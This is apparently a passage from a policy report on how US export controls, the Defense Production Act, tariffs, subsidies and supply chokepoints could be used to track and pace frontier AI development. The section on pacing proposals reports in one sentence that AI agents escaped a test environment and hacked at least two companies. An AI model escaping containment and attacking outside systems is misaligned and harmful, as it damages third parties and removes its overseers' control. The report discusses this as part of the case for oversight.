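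American companies can still receive chips without a licence in the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but monthly reports on the chips are required (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports could become a useful record of American compute abroad, but it is less clear whether BIS can make good use of them. Its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

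Chinese developers took the rule seriously. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centers, has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a report in The Information summarized in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh 2026). Refusing a rental works faster than refusing to sell a physical chip because it can take away compute that a developer already uses, while refusing a sale affects only the buyer's future supply.

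#### Checking where chips are

A licence condition is hard to enforce if the government can't tell where the chips went. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

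A fast reply from the chip is good evidence that it has stayed where it should be. Officials would have to follow up a slow reply with an inspection, because it proves little when the network may just be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key. It cannot show who is using the chip either, since a company in Shanghai can rent one that never leaves Malaysia. Location checks therefore work best alongside checks on customers.

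Nvidia has built optional tracking software for its chips, Reuters reported in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory for exported chips. The main drawback is lost trust, because buyers who fear that Washington can track their chips have more reason to buy Huawei's. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 contained a tracking or shutdown function, which Nvidia denied.

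#### What licences don't reach

A company buying chips for a data center in the United States doesn't need an export licence, so licence conditions have little effect on most of the compute that leading American developers use. They matter more when those developers build abroad. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

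Earlier rules went further. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* offered quicker deliveries to foreign data centers that the government had vetted in advance. This rewards cooperation, whereas most export controls only punish evasion. In January 2025 the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended controls to AI models themselves, covering the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for model weights.

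The conditions on H200 sales cover who uses the chips and where. BIS has not required buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report what they train. It could probably add such conditions for foreign buyers on national security grounds, but a Chinese company that already has doubts about American chips would probably refuse them.

### The Defense Production Act and AI developers

The Defense Production Act applies directly to American developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the information-gathering powers in Title VII of the law to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the proposal became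 final.

Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, officials would have learned that a very large training run was under way, but they could not have delayed it. Title I, which covers priority orders, gives the president more power. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday of that week to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

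*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government's power over Anthropic under the act depends on what it demands. The government can clearly have its orders filled first for a product that Anthropic already sells. It has a reasonable but disputed case for demanding Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, because the law lets the president allocate services on the conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that Claude without those terms is a product it doesn't sell. The government's case is weakest if it wants Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, because the law doesn't clearly let officials order a new product and such an order might also violate free speech rights.

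By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned the company's products across the government, as Lawfare reported. So nobody has tested the argument in court. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a court ruling if the company believes it, and other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least some of its work.

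Giving governments more leverage over AI does not necessarily make it safer. In this case, the government tried to use its leverage to remove limits on AI that the company was defending. The threat may also have made the DPA harder to use for other purposes. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that it would destroy bipartisan support for the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

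A president could try to use the same allocation power to restrain AI developers, perhaps by directing chips or transformers away from a company that refused a safety test. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has barely used it since, and a court might doubt that Congress meant a law written for military production to give the president control of AI. According to Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Trump said in September that the DPA and other existing laws let him deal with AI threats, but experts replied that nobody had tested such laws on the most advanced models. If Congress lets the DPA expire on December 11, the president will lose both the power to allocate goods and the power to demand information.

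### What subsidies and tariffs add

A subsidy comes with a contract, so the government can attach almost any condition the recipient will accept. The CHIPS Act, for example, limits recipients' expansion in China. But its grants go to chipmakers, and a contract with Micron does not bind the AI developers that use Micron's memory. The government could ask chipmakers to help indirectly, for instance by recording who buys each chip or building in location checks.

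Support for data centers would reach developers more directly. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease land for AI data centers. The order would have required companies that built there to assess the national security risks of the models they developed on the sites, but Trump revoked it that July. Such conditions work only on companies that need the government's help. A company as profitable as SK Hynix could refuse a grant if it disliked the terms, and so could the richest AI developers.

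Tariffs give governments revenue and customs records, which show who imported a product, where it came from and what it was worth. The chip tariff of January 2026 provides a little more information, because an importer that wants an exemption has to claim a particular use, such as an American data center. But the importer doesn't have to tell customs which models anyone will train there, and the tariff gives the government no further control over the chips once they have cleared customs.

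The government could offer tariff exemptions only to companies that let outsiders test their models. Lutnick has instead offered them in return for building factories. Once a company has earned duty-free imports by building a plant, the government can't easily ask it for safety tests in return for the same exemption. If officials withdrew the exemption to demand more, other companies would trust the next offer less.

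However, import restrictions can help enforce export controls. Stan notes that the November rule lists them among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Losing American customers would hurt Malaysia more than losing one data center's supply of chips, so the threat of import restrictions might persuade it to police its data centers. The threat would be less persuasive if the United States were already taxing Malaysian goods for other reasons.

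### Whether transformers give any leverage

Transformers are in short supply, but they give governments little leverage over AI. Many companies in several countries make them, and hospitals, factories and homes depend on the same grid as data centers. A transformer works for decades without the manufacturer's help, so a government can withhold it only before it is delivered. Governments also can't learn anything from a transformer about the models that its electricity helps to train.

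Because transformers take so long to arrive, a large order can reveal a planned data center more than two years before it opens. Regulators could combine these orders with grid connection applications to map where AI compute will be. They would have to remove duplicates and other large users, such as steel mills, but a list of sites needing several hundred megawatts would be short enough to check by hand.

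Controlling the electricity supply gives a government more power than controlling transformers. A 2025 Texas law, written to prevent blackouts, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be ready for the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. In an AI emergency, a government could in theory use a similar power to shut down a site within minutes, though backup generators would keep many servers running for hours or days, and a developer could move the work to another site.

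Withholding transformers would not put much pressure on China either. China makes its own transformers and core steel, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe its vast expansion of power supply as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. Huawei's Horinger site fits this account. Epoch AI estimates that it has cooling for 286 megawatts of servers and uses 170, so Huawei is not waiting for electrical equipment there.

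### How leverage wears away

Policies that relieve a shortage by adding suppliers can weaken a chokepoint, because a ban holds only if every supplier's government refuses to sell. Suppose three governments each control one supplier of a component, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing to sell to a rival in a given year. The chance that all three refuse is about 73% (0.9³), compared with 90% if there were only one supplier.

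A government's leverage depends more on where suppliers are than on how many there are. If Micron takes market share from SK Hynix, the United States gains direct legal power over memory that it now controls mainly through the foreign direct product rule. A successful American rival to ASML would have a similar effect on lithography and leave the Netherlands with less influence. American subsidies for domestic plants can therefore increase the United States' leverage while reducing its allies', whereas new suppliers in China reduce the leverage of both.

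China's progress in memory will weaken the controls on HBM, but not all the controls at once. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028, even as its lead in usable memory shrinks to 11 times. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about a ninth as much compute. If this forecast is right, the most valuable leverage will move from memory to the lithography machines that limit Huawei's processors.

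American leverage over China also depends on China wanting the goods. The Chinese government made the H200 almost useless as a bargaining tool by blocking imports of the chip, since the United States can't threaten to withhold something China has already refused. High-bandwidth memory and servicing for DUV machines are better bargaining tools because Chinese companies still want both.

#### Allies

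The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help enforce its export controls, yet it imposes or threatens tariffs on all four. There is little evidence so far that tariffs have made them relax any control. The Dutch government has kept the EUV ban through every tariff dispute, and its objection to the MATCH Act concerns American power over Dutch companies rather than tariffs. Any damage would more likely come from allies declining new requests, such as limiting servicing or joining a new licensing system, and that is hard to measure.

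#### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoint because it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and the motors that position wafers in lithography machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Several carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks.

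In June and July 2025 the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software for China and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there again. Lutnick said publicly that the chip was part of the agreement on magnets. A tariff had therefore provoked a retaliation that led the government to give up part of an export control.

In October 2025 China claimed the right to license some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of its rare earths, copying the American foreign direct product rule. It said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The following month it suspended those rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended for the same period a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by firms on the list.

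Retaliation can also hit allies. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

Other countries can replace Chinese rare earths faster than China can replace EUV machines, because the chemistry is well known and the main obstacles are cost and pollution. The Pentagon's investment in MP Materials is a targeted tool for doing so, and it may protect the chip controls better than a new restriction on chips would. Until replacement plants are running, China can retaliate against any new American control by restricting rare earths, which pressures presidents to treat controls as negotiable. Democrats pressed Trump on this when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI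 export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. OpenAI endorsed the idea and offered to contribute to government-led work (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

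Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, makes a more detailed proposal. Leading developers would have to assess risks and let outsiders test their models, with some evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a delay Parekh calls a speed limit on AI improving itself.

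Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind the others. A law solves this among American companies but not between the United States and China. According to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and all of that lead, and developers would have to wait again with each much stronger model.

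Export controls could make such a wait less risky by widening the lead. The DeepSeek researchers thought the lead might grow to nine months, but only if American companies completely stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of their models. The companies hold that power, and controls on chips or machines don't give it to governments.

Trade tools would help with some limits much more than with others:

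| Limit | What inspectors would need to know | Trade tool that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | How many chips a developer used, and for how long | DPA Title VII |
| Outside testing of models | How the model behaves | None directly |
| A wait before a model helps build its successor | What staff and models do inside the company | None |
| Power to block a training run | Where the run will take place | Perhaps DPA allocation, which is untested |
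| A joint US–China limit on training | Where each country's large groups of chips are | Export licences, location checks, and memory and lithography records |

The wait is the hardest limit to check from outside, because a model that writes code for its successor uses the same kind of chips, in the same buildings, as a model that answers customers. Evaluators inside the company could look at its records, which is presumably why Amodei wants them there. Congress would have to require companies to admit them, because no trade tool gives officials access to a developer's offices.

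A joint limit with China would suit trade tools better, because inspectors could ignore small sites. If the limit were 10^27 operations, someone hiding 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to exceed it. Inspectors could also compare different suppliers' records. If memory makers had delivered eight million stacks for a chip that uses eight, there should be about a million finished chips, and a large shortfall would suggest that someone was hiding chips. ASML could provide a similar check, since it knows where it delivered its lithography machines and its engineers visit many of the factories that use them. Ending ASML's servicing in China, as some in Congress wanted, would remove one of the few ways outsiders can see what Chinese chip factories are doing.

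These checks would become less reliable as China made more of its own memory and machines. Inspectors would then need access to CXMT and SMIC, which only the Chinese government could grant. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that each country could use alone and others that need both to cooperate. An early agreement would have the advantage of letting inspectors start from a supply of chips that foreign companies' records already cover fairly well.

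Tariffs and equipment shortages would slow the buildout without helping anyone check compliance with a limit. In the earlier example, a 25% duty on servers left a company with 13% less data-center capacity for the same money. If a developer's compute triples every year, having 13% less puts it about six and a half weeks behind schedule. The developer could make up the difference by moving chips from serving customers to training, so its largest training run might not shrink. A transformer shortage has a similar weakness, and it delays careful and careless developers alike. Subsidies for chip plants speed up the buildout, but their contract terms could make chips easier to trace.

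The US government has shown little interest in using its leverage to slow American developers. In September, Trump promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*), and days later he rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). When the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies at the end of that month, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) thought Amodei's November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will, however, control both houses of Congress from January.

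The administration has some control over AI models that does not depend on chips or tariffs. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's new framework for advanced models as a licensing system in practice. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.
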